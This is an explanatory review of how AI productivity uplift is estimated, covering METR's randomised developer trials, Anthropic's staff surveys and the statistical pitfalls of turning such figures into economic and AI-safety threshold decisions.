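# Using estimates of AI productivity uplift as evidence for policy and safety decisions

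## What an uplift estimate is and how it enters a decision

An AI uplift estimate is a figure for how much more people or organisations get done with AI than they would without it. Published estimates range from a slowdown of about a fifth to gains of more than tenfold. They inform both economic and safety decisions. The economic ones are more familiar. For example, a central bank setting interest rates wants to know whether AI lets the economy grow faster without inflation. AI companies make most of the safety decisions, which depend on whether AI is speeding up AI development. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a threshold at a doubling of the pace of its own AI progress.

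Uplift is the change in output, speed or value that access to AI causes, compared with the same people working without it. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the AI, because no programmer can do the same task for the first time both with AI and without it. Every estimate therefore combines a measurement with an inference about the counterfactual, and most disputes about uplift are about that inference. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of rules for randomized trials of AI, prefers the term "treatment effect" because "uplift" suggests improvement, and AI can leave performance unchanged or make it worse.

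A before-and-after figure compares two periods that may differ in more than AI use, so it isn't a comparison with the counterfactual. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day into the company's codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's article on how far Claude speeds up the company's own work. (The article's introduction gives the baseline as 2021–2025, which would include a year when output was already climbing.) Even without AI, an engineer in 2026 would have different projects, colleagues and computing power from an engineer in 2024. AI may also use more lines of code to do the same job. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

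The same article has a number that does address the counterfactual. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams to compare their output with what it would have been without AI models, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic asked the right question, but the answers are guesses, and it expects the true figure to be somewhat lower.

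AI safety researchers also use "uplift" for how much AI helps people carry out dangerous tasks, such as making a biological or chemical weapon. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of this kind, describes the common design, in which one group gets AI tools and a control group has only basic internet access. The studies compared in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) mostly measure whether participants did better at the dangerous task. This kind of uplift is a different quantity from productivity uplift, and a large value of one does not imply a large or small value of the other.

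### Percentages and speed multiples

The best-known trial in the field comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, had 16 experienced programmers complete 246 tasks from software projects they knew well, and let chance decide for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when they could. The quantity behind that figure is the percentage change in time:

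$$S = \frac{\text{time with AI}}{\text{time without AI}} - 1$$

A speed multiple is the time a task takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI, or $1/(1+S)$. For a task that takes 19% longer with AI, the multiple is 1/1.19, or 0.84, so the programmers worked at 84% of their unaided speed. For a task that takes 18% less time, it is 1/0.82, or 1.22.

The productivity multiple rises increasingly fast as the share of time saved grows. A 50% saving gives a multiple of 2, an 80% saving gives 5, and a 90% saving gives 10. So a ten-point error barely changes the multiple when the saving is near zero, but mistaking an 80% saving for 90% doubles it. Claims of tenfold uplift therefore depend on accurately measuring the small amount of time the work still takes.

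Estimates also differ in their sign conventions. In the formula above, a negative number means faster work, so METR (2026), in an update on a later trial, reports "a speedup of -18%", which could be misread as a slowdown. METR (2026) uses the opposite sign in a note on how AI changes the tasks people choose. An engineer whose eight hours of work now take six has an uplift of +33% under that note's convention and −25% under the trial's formula. The speed multiple is 1.33 either way, which is a good reason to convert estimates to speed multiples before comparing them. The word "speedup" is also loose here, as Becker and colleagues admit in a footnote, because speed is a rate and they report a change in time.

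### Where the estimates come from

Estimates draw on five sources of evidence. One is the randomised controlled trial, which assigns AI access to people or tasks at random. Those without AI show what would have happened without it, so researchers can attribute a difference in average results to the AI. These trials are often small, and participants always know whether they have the AI. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports both limits for its own trial, in which five people tried to reproduce the results of 20 papers.

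Survey respondents have to imagine how their work would have gone without AI. When METR surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent reported that AI made them three times as fast, but said it made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question.

Output counts, such as Anthropic's lines of code, are easy to collect. But they can rise without a gain in productivity, because AI may write wordier code or lead people to split one piece of work into several.

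Usage logs record what people did with AI but not how long the same work would have taken without it, so that time has to be estimated. METR (2026) used a language model to estimate it for 5,305 coding sessions by seven of its staff. The resulting time savings ranged from about 1.5x to 13x, which METR treats as a soft upper bound on the real productivity gain.

Finally, there are trends in model capability. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that capabilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Anthropic reports that the length of the tasks models can reliably complete on their own has been doubling roughly every four months. That trend measures models working without people, so it is evidence about uplift only when combined with a further argument about what people do with the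 models.

Of these, only the trial creates the missing comparison, while the others require a guess at it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* says that logs and surveys can show that AI use and higher output go together, but not that one caused the other. It also says that measuring the same people before they had AI cannot replace a control group.

### Confidence intervals and selection effects

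Trials have problems too, and an invented example shows the two that matter most. An insurance office has 100 clerks, and its manager runs a trial in which a coin toss decides for each claim whether the clerk may use AI. Claims take an average of 60 minutes without AI and 50 minutes with it, so clerks work 1.2 times as fast with AI. But the trial covers few claims, and a run of easy ones on the AI side could have produced the same gap. A statistician therefore reports a confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, given the study's statistical assumptions. Suppose the interval for claims handled with AI runs from 40 to 63 minutes. Clerks would then be working between 1.5 and 0.95 times as fast with AI, so the data are compatible with anything from a large gain to a slight loss.

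Now suppose only 70 clerks took part. The other 30 had come to rely on AI and refused to join because they would have had to do half their claims without it. With AI, they finish a claim in 30 minutes instead of the 60 they used to need. The average across the whole office is then 44 minutes, a multiple of 1.36, compared with the trial's estimate of 1.2. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the people or tasks in a study differ systematically from those left out. More data from the same 70 clerks would make the result more misleading, because a trial ten times the size would narrow the interval to roughly 47 to 54 minutes, which excludes the true average of 44.

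Something close to this happened to METR. Its second trial began in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the original study.

| Trial and group | Change in time (95% interval) | Speed multiple (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues, early 2025 | +19% (+2% to +39%) | 0.84 (0.72 to 0.98) |
| METR, from August 2025, returning programmers | −18% (−38% to +9%) | 1.22 (0.92 to 1.61) |
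| METR, from August 2025, new programmers | −4% (−15% to +9%) | 1.04 (0.92 to 1.18) |

Both of the later intervals include zero effect. They account for chance variation but not for tasks that programmers never submitted. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers told METR that they were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, and others declined to join the study for the same reason. METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than its figures, but considers the data very weak evidence of how much larger.

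### From a task to a decision

Most of these measurements are of tasks, but they inform decisions about an economy or the pace of AI development. People usually use the effect on a task to infer the effect on a worker, then on an organisation, then on the economy or AI progress, and then decide what to do. Each step adds an assumption that cannot be checked with the original measurement.

The same speed-up on a task can imply different uplifts for a worker, depending on whether the hours spent on that task are counted before or after AI changed the working day. METR gives the example of a researcher who now spends four hours coding with AI at four times the normal speed, and four hours in meetings at the normal speed. That day's work would have taken 20 hours without AI, so the uplift is 2.5. If the researcher instead spent four hours coding before AI arrived, the same speed-up cuts an eight-hour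 day to five hours, and the uplift is 1.6. Neither calculation accounts for whether the extra code was worth writing.

Faster work by individuals may not speed up the organisation, because it may pile up at another step. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot check code as quickly as Claude writes it. The Decoder, a technology news site, also points to processes and incentives, and notes that many companies do not directly measure productivity in knowledge work. *AI and jobs*, a broad review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), found gains of 20–60% in controlled trials, 15–30% in field experiments, and generally less in natural experiments, where researchers study a change they did not arrange. Traditional companies often changed little in how they worked despite the individual gains. Some of the decline across study types may reflect differences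 in tasks and people, so it suggests that gains are lost between the worker and the organisation but does not measure how much.

To estimate AI's effect on the whole economy, an analyst has to decide how much of all work a measured time saving applies to. In a 2025 estimate, Tamkin and McCrory started from conversations in which Claude cut task time by 80%, applied that saving to about 11% of work weighted by wages, and arrived at a productivity gain of roughly 17%. METR suspects this is too high. Claude may well save someone 80% of the time needed to translate a paragraph, but AI would not necessarily save 80% of the time on everything a translator does.

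The other branch leads to AI progress. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes this as a loop in which more capable models supply more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces more capable models. Some of the gain is probably lost at the second step, because researchers also need computing power for their experiments.

Kwa (2026) works through this case with numbers, in a note that others at METR partly dispute. Kwa starts from Anthropic's eightfold rise in code and assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI and that AI helps them with nothing else. Under a standard economic formula, each researcher then becomes 8^0.5, or 2.83, times as productive. On one rough estimate of how labour and computing power combine, overall research speeds up by a factor of 2.83^0.55, or 1.77, which is less than Anthropic's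 doubling.

The answer leans heavily on the "half". Kwa chose it as roughly the median of what people found reasonable when asked, and says the uncertainty is substantial. Put the coding share at 30% and the same two formulas give 1.4; put it at 70% and they give 2.2. A guess about how researchers divided their days before AI is enough to move the result from one side of the threshold to the other. The line count matters too. If today's code is 1.83 times as wordy as the old, which is Kwa's admittedly shaky central figure, the eightfold rise is really 4.4-fold and the final answer drops to about 1.5. (Any help from AI on work other than coding would push it back up.)

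Another approach is to measure AI progress directly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) did this with unusual access to the company. As summarised in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3, and that AI probably accounted for a majority of the acceleration. This approach avoids the guesses about coding time, but it requires a judgement about how much of the acceleration came from AI and how much from computing power, staff or other inputs. Outsiders can do little to check that judgement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

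The last step, from estimate to action, is easy to overlook because it involves no new data. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, argue that the step from evidence to a claim and the step from a claim to a decision each need their own justification. They write about AI systems that judge people, such as hiring tools, but their test for uncertain evidence also works well for uplift estimates. The test is whether the action would be right across the whole range that the evidence supports. An interval of 1.3 to 3 is good enough for a government that only needs to know whether AI progress has sped up, but a company can't use it to determine whether it has crossed a threshold of 2, especially if the threshold counts only the acceleration caused by AI.

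## The different quantities called productivity uplift

In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a report on its tests of the new model, published on 7 April 2026), Anthropic said it had asked technical staff how much "productivity uplift they experience from Claude Mythos Preview relative to zero AI assistance". The answers varied widely, with a geometric mean "on the order of 4×". (The geometric mean suits multiples; for 2× and 8× it is 4×, a factor of two from each.) Anthropic said it took the figure seriously and found it consistent with its own experience of the model. METR describes the survey as a poll of 130 people on Slack, so it is almost certainly the March 2026 poll that Anthropic explained more fully in June.

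Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that readers could not tell what was four times larger. One natural reading is that Anthropic would be just as well off if its technical staff lost all their AI tools but got four hours of work done in every hour. Greenblatt thought a 4x gain in this sense was very unlikely and guessed, with low confidence, that the true figure was about 1.55x. If the figure had been 4x, Greenblatt would have expected AI to fully automate coding in about 1.3 years rather than four years.

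Another number in the card made the 4x harder to interpret. Anthropic estimated that uplift would have to be roughly ten times larger, around 40x, to double the overall pace of AI progress. Greenblatt, using a different estimate of how labour and computing power combine, expected that doubling at about 5x. The two may disagree about how research works, or their figures may measure different things. Greenblatt's 5x describes staff who do everything five times as fast, and a survey answer of 40x might be a much weaker claim than that.

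### Five quantities

Greenblatt's Redwood Research essay separates four things that "productivity uplift" could mean. METR's work on value adds a fifth.

| Quantity | The question |
|---|---|
| Serial labour acceleration | How many times faster would all staff have to work, with no AI, to be as useful to the organisation as they are now? |
| Parallel labour acceleration | How many times as many staff, equally skilled but with no AI, would be as useful? |
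| Speed-up of current work | How many times longer would last week's work have taken without AI? |
| Share of work done by AI | What fraction of the work, such as lines of code, did AI produce? |
| Value uplift | How many times more is someone's total work worth with AI than without it? |

A serial acceleration shortens a project much more than a parallel one of the same size, because some steps can't be split among extra people. In a hypothetical ten-month project, four months might go on steps that only one person can work on at a time. If everyone works four times as fast, the project takes 2.5 months. With four times as many people, it still takes 5.5 months even if they divide the rest of the work perfectly.

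Survey respondents may not distinguish between two quantities called productivity uplift. METR asked technical workers how many copies of themselves working without AI their team would need to hire to replace them. It also asked how many months of work without AI would match the value of their last month's work. METR expected the number of copies to be higher than the number of months, because work is less efficient when split among people, but the answers did not clearly show this.

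For one person, value uplift and serial acceleration are nearly the same. If AI doubles the value of someone's work, they would have to do everything twice as fast to produce the same value without AI, assuming that doubling all of their output doubles its value. For a whole company, the two can differ because faster individuals may all be waiting for the same reviewer.

### Why AI doing 90% of the work is not a tenfold speed-up

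If AI takes over tasks that used to take up 90% of the time a job required, and handing them over takes no time, people can get ten times as much done. But when AI is said to do 90% of the work, the figure is usually a share of something easier to count, such as lines of code, so it does not by itself imply a tenfold gain.

Suppose an engineer used to spend four hours of an eight-hour day coding. AI now writes 90% of the lines, but these are the easier ones, which used to take 60% of the coding time. The engineer still spends 1.6 hours writing the hard lines, plus an hour explaining the job to the AI and checking its work. Work that used to take eight hours now takes 6.6, a productivity multiple of about 1.2.

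The hour spent explaining and checking also makes the share itself hard to define. Greenblatt points out that people may spend a lot of time learning enough about a problem to tell the AI what to do, and it isn't clear whose work that is.

Anthropic's staff show the same gap on a smaller scale. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025. On average, they used Claude in 59% of their work and reported a 50% gain in productivity. If Claude had done all of that 59% alone, the same arithmetic would make them 2.4 times as productive, not 1.5 times. But more than half of them said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work. The questionnaire, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, had separate questions for the share of work involving Claude and for productivity. The productivity question was about getting more done in the same time, so the 50%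 measures the gain in the quantity of work but not the value of the extra work.

### How one speed-up can mean 1.6x, 2x or 4x

Suppose a researcher splits an eight-hour day equally between coding and other work, such as planning experiments. If an hour of unaided work of either kind produces one unit, the day produces four units of each. AI then makes coding four times as fast but doesn't speed up the other work. If the researcher now codes for $c$ hours, the day produces $4c$ units of code and $8-c$ units of other work. The increase in the day's value depends on how well one kind of work can substitute for the other.

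If the researcher needs the two in fixed proportion, like left and right shoes, the value of a day is the smaller of the two quantities. Before AI that was 4. With AI, the best plan is to make the quantities equal:

$$4c = 8 - c \quad\Rightarrow\quad c = 1.6$$

That gives 6.4 units of each, an uplift of 6.4/4 = 1.6. The researcher now codes for 1.6 hours a day and spends most of the time saved on the slower work.

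Now let value be the square root of the product of the two quantities. More code is always worth something, but less and less without other work to go with it. Before AI the value was $\sqrt{4 \times 4} = 4$. With AI it is

$$\sqrt{4c\,(8-c)}$$

which is largest when $c = 4$, since the product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal. The researcher keeps the old timetable and produces 16 units of code and four of other work. The value is $\sqrt{64} = 8$, an uplift of 2.

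With perfect substitutes, a unit of code is worth as much as a unit of anything else, and value is the sum of the units. That sum was 8 before AI and is $4c + (8-c) = 8 + 3c$ with AI, so the researcher maximizes value by coding all day, which produces 32 units, an uplift of 4. This assumption is the least realistic of the three for research, since it implies that a laboratory could drop planning and lose nothing.

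Kwa gives the general formula:

$$U = \left[\beta\, g^{\,\sigma-1} + (1-\beta)\right]^{1/(\sigma-1)}$$

Here $U$ is the uplift, $\beta$ is the share of time spent coding before AI, and $g$ is how many times faster AI makes coding. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily one kind of work replaces the other. With $\beta = 0.5$ and $g = 4$, the formula gives 1.6 when $\sigma$ is 0, approaches 2 as $\sigma$ approaches 1, and approaches 4 as $\sigma$ grows without limit.

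An uplift estimate based on a count of output is less sensitive to $\sigma$ than one based on coding speed, because the count also reflects how people rearrange their time. Kwa shows this with Anthropic's eightfold rise in code per person. If $\sigma$ is 0.5, researchers must be coding about 23 times as fast but spending only 17% of their time coding. If $\sigma$ is 2, they must be coding 4.8 times as fast and spending 83% of their time coding. The uplift is 2.75 in the first case and 2.91 in the second. Both figures assume that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be and that AI speeds up all code equally. When Kwa assumes that AI helps less with high-stakes code, the uplift falls to between 2.33 and 2.66.

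### Old tasks, new tasks and value

The same example shows why the choice of tasks matters so much. METR calls the speed-up on someone's working day before AI "uplift on old tasks", and the speed-up on the day they choose now "uplift on new tasks", which is the same as Greenblatt's speed-up of current work. If people divide their time sensibly and know how much AI helps with each task, value uplift lies between the two:

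$$U_{\text{old}} \leq U_{\text{value}} \leq U_{\text{new}}$$

| How coding and other work combine | Hours coding with AI | Old tasks | Value | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed proportion | 1.6 | 1.6x | 1.6x | 1.6x |
| Square root of the product | 4 | 1.6x | 2x | 2.5x |
| Perfect substitutes | 8 | 1.6x | 4x | 4x |

The gap between these measures widens as AI improves. Under the square-root rule, if AI made coding 20 times as fast, the researcher would be 1.9 times as fast on old tasks and 10.5 times as fast on new ones, and the value of the day would be 4.5 times as high. Confusing the measures therefore made little difference when AI gave modest help, but with current models it can change the answer by a factor of several.

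A smaller example shows where the two limits come from. Suppose a chart takes an hour to make by hand and 15 minutes with AI, and a researcher who used to make two a week now makes ten. AI saves 1.5 hours on the original two charts. The real gain is at least that, since the researcher chose to make the other eight and presumably benefited from them. Multiplying the 45-minute saving by all ten charts gives 7.5 hours, which is too high because the researcher would already have been making the other eight if each were worth an hour. METR proves the general case in a mathematical note, where the true gain is an area under a demand curve and the two estimates are rectangles, one smaller than that area and one larger.

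### Work that exists only because AI made it cheap

This kind of extra work is common. Staff in Anthropic's 2025 survey estimated that they would not have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work without Claude. Their examples included interactive data dashboards, documentation, and exploratory work that would not have been worth doing by hand. In usage records, 8.6% of tasks in Claude Code, the company's coding tool, also dealt with small annoyances that people would normally put off.

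A small amount of this work can produce a large speed-up figure. METR imagines an academic who spends four hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Even if AI doesn't speed up the work in the other 36 hours, the week's work would have taken 156 hours without it, a speed-up of 3.9x. If the website is worth no more than what the academic would otherwise have done in those four hours, the value uplift is 1x, which means no gain.

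METR calls a job a "Cadillac task" when someone does it only because AI has made it quick and it adds much less value than its speed-up suggests. Kwa lists some from METR's own staff, including a tool for drawing the dependencies between a project's tasks and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for one sanity check. Kwa also argues that such work can't be worthless. If AI makes a job at most 25 times as fast and someone still chooses it over ordinary coding, work that would have taken an hour without AI should be worth at least a twenty-fifth of an hour of ordinary coding. This argument holds only if people choose tasks for their value to the research, and Kwa admits that coding with AI may just be more fun.

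METR suspects that Anthropic's employees think of their new tasks when they answer productivity questions, which would raise their estimates. But Anthropic had asked about projects they would have worked on anyway. Read strictly, that question comes close to measuring the speed-up on old tasks, and METR's inequality would then put the value uplift at 4x or more. Respondents probably did not read it that strictly. Someone on the same project as before can still spend the day on charts and checks that nobody would have bothered to do by hand. If the 4x is really a speed-up on new tasks, then in the half-coding example with the square-root rule, AI makes coding seven times as fast but raises the value of the researcher's work only 2.6x. Measured on old tasks, the same researcher is 1.75 times as fast, which is close to Greenblatt's guess.

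### Valuable work that speed figures leave out

A speed figure can also be too low. One engineer in the 2025 Anthropic study, who normally worked on the parts of a system that users never see, built a complex user interface with Claude and said it would not have been possible otherwise. That work has no speed multiple, because there is no completion time without AI to compare it with. A measure based on tasks people already did before AI would omit the interface, however useful it was.

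Others in the study spent more time on certain tasks once they had Claude. Some were cleaning up its mistakes, which is a real loss of productivity. But some were persisting with problems they would once have given up on, or testing their code more thoroughly. Measuring only the time taken would record a slowdown in both cases.

The same job can count for nothing on one measure of uplift and a great deal on another. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut a class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Uplift measured on the tasks people were already doing would leave this work out, because they had long been putting it off, while uplift measured on the tasks now done with AI would count it as four years of labour, more than Anthropic had been willing to devote to it. The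 value of the fixes depends on how much trouble the errors were causing, which a time estimate doesn't measure.

Asking people about value directly avoids both problems, but value is harder to judge than time. METR defined value as what respondents, their team or their leadership would find valuable, and worded the question in several ways. It designed the question about months of unaided work and another about fractions of value so that one answer would be roughly the reciprocal of the other. The answers did not match, and the size of the gap surprised METR.

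## Controlled trials and why they are becoming harder to run

A controlled trial measures how people work without AI instead of relying on them to imagine it. It needs participants who are willing to work without AI whenever they are randomly assigned to, and METR could still find such people in early 2025.

### METR's first trial

Becker and colleagues recruited 16 programmers through their own professional networks and by approaching active contributors to large open-source projects. On average, the programmers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had about 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour. Each programmer listed real jobs from their project, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for that job. When AI was allowed, they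 could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Randomly assigning tasks, rather than people, to be done with or without AI lets the trial compare each programmer's work with AI to their own work without it. This keeps differences in skill from obscuring AI's effect in a trial of only 16 people. The programmers defined each task before it was assigned, so using AI couldn't inflate the results by leading them to split one job into three.

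The programmers finished 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without it, at about two hours each. The raw average time was 34% longer with AI allowed, but the tasks assigned to the AI-allowed group happened to be slightly harder, judging by the programmers' own forecasts. Adjusting for this reduced the difference to 19%, with an interval from 2% to 39%. An adjustment this large shows how much luck matters in a trial of this size, although METR found a similar slowdown when it analysed the data in other ways.

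Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought the cut had been 20%. Outside experts were further off, with 34 economists predicting a cut of 39% and 54 machine learning specialists predicting 38%. The programmers believed they had worked 1.25 times as fast with AI, but the measured figure was 0.84, so they overestimated their speed by about half. Even if the true figure was 0.98, the top of the interval, they overestimated it by more than a quarter.

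They were decent judges of time in general. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with how long tasks really took (1 would be perfect), but they misjudged the effect of AI. This is a good reason to be wary of self-reported uplift, including the threefold speed-up in METR's 2026 survey. It doesn't provide a correction factor, though, because the errors 16 people made about early-2025 tools don't show how far to reduce an estimate made a year later about much better tools.

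METR examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown, using screen recordings, interviews and comparisons within the data. It found support for five:

- The programmers were too optimistic about AI, which may have led them to use it where it didn't help.
- They knew their projects very well, and the slowdown was larger on the tasks they knew best.
- The projects were large and complex, and programmers reported that AI did worse in them.
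- The AI was unreliable. Programmers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output.
- The AI lacked the unwritten knowledge that people pick up from years on a project.

METR found evidence against six other explanations, including cheating (three cases in 54 recordings) and the use of outdated models. Ten remained unclear. For example, AI may have led people to do more work on each task, since they wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast task time when they could use it. People who rely heavily on AI may also have been less likely to volunteer. METR warns against putting much weight on any single explanation, because dividing 246 tasks into subgroups leaves few in each.

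Most of the five supported explanations concern experts working on large, old projects with the AI of early 2025. Becker and colleagues say their results are consistent with large speed-ups on new projects or unfamiliar code, so the 19% slowdown is not an estimate for programming in general.

### The second trial

METR's second trial, which began in August 2025, covered 143 projects and more than 800 tasks. Over the year, more programmers started using agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which carry out whole tasks instead of suggesting lines of code. In February, METR (2026) reported time savings of 18% for returning programmers and 4% for new recruits, but called the data an unreliable signal of how much AI was helping. Some people still cited the 18% figure as proof of an 18% productivity boost. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026), a blog post on the update, was written to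 correct this misreading.

METR's first difficulty was recruitment. Some programmers refused to give up AI for half their work, and METR probably lost others by cutting the pay to $50 an hour. One programmer who did join said that working without AI was "like trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber.

Many participants also withheld tasks. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. A single task like that can matter more than all the others. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks. Nine take two hours each with or without AI, and AI cuts the tenth from 20 hours to two. The whole list takes 38 hours without AI and 20 with it, a multiple of 1.9. If the programmer withholds the tenth task, even a perfectly run trial will find a multiple of 1. (The real gain is smaller than 1.9 if nobody would have bothered to do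 the tenth task by hand.)

Programmers in the trial also left some tasks unfinished after random assignment. Some were less likely to complete a task if they had to do it without AI, and one completed none of those tasks. If programmers mostly abandoned slow tasks, the completed ones make work without AI look faster than it is.

Agents also made it hard to measure how long a task took. A programmer might give three agents three jobs that would each take an hour by hand, and have all three finished an hour later. If each job is recorded as taking an hour, AI seems to have saved no time, even though the programmer did three hours of work in one. METR judged this problem less serious than the missing people and tasks, but it will get worse as people run more agents.

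METR therefore treats its estimates as likely lower bounds. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) goes further, saying the data suggest that newer models cause "material acceleration", although both groups' intervals include zero effect. The evidence for a change since the first trial is stronger. A rough calculation from the published intervals, treating the two trials as independent, puts the returning programmers' result about 2.3 standard errors (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) from the 2025 result. Chance would produce a gap that large about one time in forty. But the ten who returned weren't a random subset of the original 16, and both their pay and their tasks had changed, so better AI may not explain the whole gap.

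*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, posted in March 2026 by a writer known as TFD, examines how much the effect varied within the second trial. It estimates that AI cut the time tasks took by 6% across the whole sample. The cut was 12% on tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The programmer who gained most saved an estimated 25%. People may therefore have some idea of which tasks AI will help with, even if they overestimate how much. If so, the trial lost useful data when programmers withheld tasks.

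TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and programmers were missing and that they resembled the high end of those observed. That raised the overall saving to 20%, a multiple of 1.25. The estimate is loose, since TFD chose the one-hour cut-off after some experimenting, deliberately leaned towards large effects, and did not calculate intervals. It may still be too low, because the method assumes the missing tasks and people are like those already in the data, and a job that takes two hours instead of 20 is far outside that range.

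### Trials in other workplaces

Most other experiments have found gains. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) summarises the best-known early ones, by Noy and Zhang (writing), Dell'Acqua and colleagues (consulting), Cui and colleagues (software) and Brynjolfsson and colleagues (customer support). Two others are *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024), which tested Google's internal tools on its own engineers, and *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which studied customer support at the Chinese retailer Alibaba. All six experiments tested AI from 2024 or earlier, so their estimates are now mostly of historical interest, though their designs are still useful examples.

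| Work | Participants | Design | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing (Noy and Zhang) | 444 professionals | Randomised, online | Time down 0.83 SD, quality up 0.45 SD |
| Consulting (Dell'Acqua and colleagues) | 758 consultants | Randomised, set tasks | 12.2% more tasks, done 25.1% faster |
| Software (Cui and colleagues) | 4,867 programmers | Three randomised field experiments | 26% more tasks |
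| Software (Paradis and colleagues) | 96 engineers | Randomised, one set task | About 21% less time |
| Customer support (Brynjolfsson and colleagues) | 5,172 agents | Company rollout, not randomised | 15% more issues resolved per hour |
| Customer support (Ni and colleagues) | 5,940 agents | Randomised for four weeks | Chats 1.1% shorter |

Standard deviation (SD) measures how widely people's results are spread. The consulting gains come from tasks that suited the AI, and Ni and colleagues note that performance may fall on tasks that don't suit it.

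An older trial of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, shows how easily these numbers are misreported. Becker and colleagues report that Copilot reduced the time taken by 56%, a speed multiple of 2.3. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) describes the same result as a 55.8% productivity increase, which would be a multiple of 1.56. The task was also easy for AI, since it was to write a very basic web server, and similar code probably appeared many times in the models' training data.

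The details of Alibaba's trial explain some of the large gap between the two customer-support results. In early 2024, Alibaba randomly gave about half of 5,940 fairly new agents access to an assistant that suggested what a customer's problem was and how to solve it. Agents with access took 7.9% less time to identify the problem. But that step takes only about 36 seconds of a chat that lasts nearly eight minutes, so even a large gain there can't shorten the chat much. Agents also used the suggestions in only about a fifth of their chats. Ni and colleagues estimate that using the assistant cuts the time to identify the problem by 27.6% and the length of the chat by 4.1%, roughly four times the effect of having access to it. A company deciding whether to buy such a tool should look at the smaller figures, which measure the effect of access, because buying the tool doesn't ensure that agents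 will use it.

Trials reported in 2026 have tested somewhat newer models. Between September and November 2025, Cruces and colleagues gave 1,174 adults in Argentina a business problem designed to take about 20 minutes, some with an assistant based on GPT-4.1 and some without. The assistant raised scores by 1.24 standard deviations among people with less education and 0.83 among those with more, closing about three-quarters of the gap between the two groups.

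*AI and the future of work* (2026) describes a pilot trial in which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) aimed for a representative sample of the country's workforce. AISI divided four tasks, each based on an activity common to many jobs, among 500 people recruited online. Those with AI scored 25% higher and earned 61% more points per minute, but AISI found no statistically significant difference in time. Those two gains together imply that people with AI took roughly 22% less time, so the trial was probably too small to distinguish a sizeable reduction from chance. Results also differed greatly by task. AI cut the time needed to interpret information for others by 42%, but made no significant difference of any kind to planning and prioritising work.

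### What randomisation leaves open

A trial that retains its participants and tasks measures the average effect of AI on those people, with those tasks and tools. Applying the result elsewhere requires further argument, because results can differ substantially even when the tool is the same. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* reports that in experiments by Cui and colleagues, access to Copilot raised the weekly number of pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) by 12.9–21.8% at Microsoft but 7.5–8.7% at Accenture.

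A LessWrong post, *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, tries to quantify this problem for METR's first trial. It assumes that the effect of AI varies between trials about as much as effects do in medicine and economics. Repeat trials could then plausibly find that tasks take anywhere from 55% less time to 193% more with AI, even if the AI has not improved. The post estimates a 66–79% chance, depending on the assumptions, that the average effect across all such trials is a slowdown. One trial can't show how much results vary between trials, so the exact range deserves little weight. But applying METR's range of 2% to 39% to other programmers assumes no variation, which is harder to defend.

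The tasks in trials are also simpler than most professional work. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues classify over 70% of the experiments they reviewed as studies of simple, well-defined tasks. It isn't obvious which way this biases the results. AI may do better on such tasks, but the programmers in METR's second trial held back the jobs on which AI would have saved them the most time.

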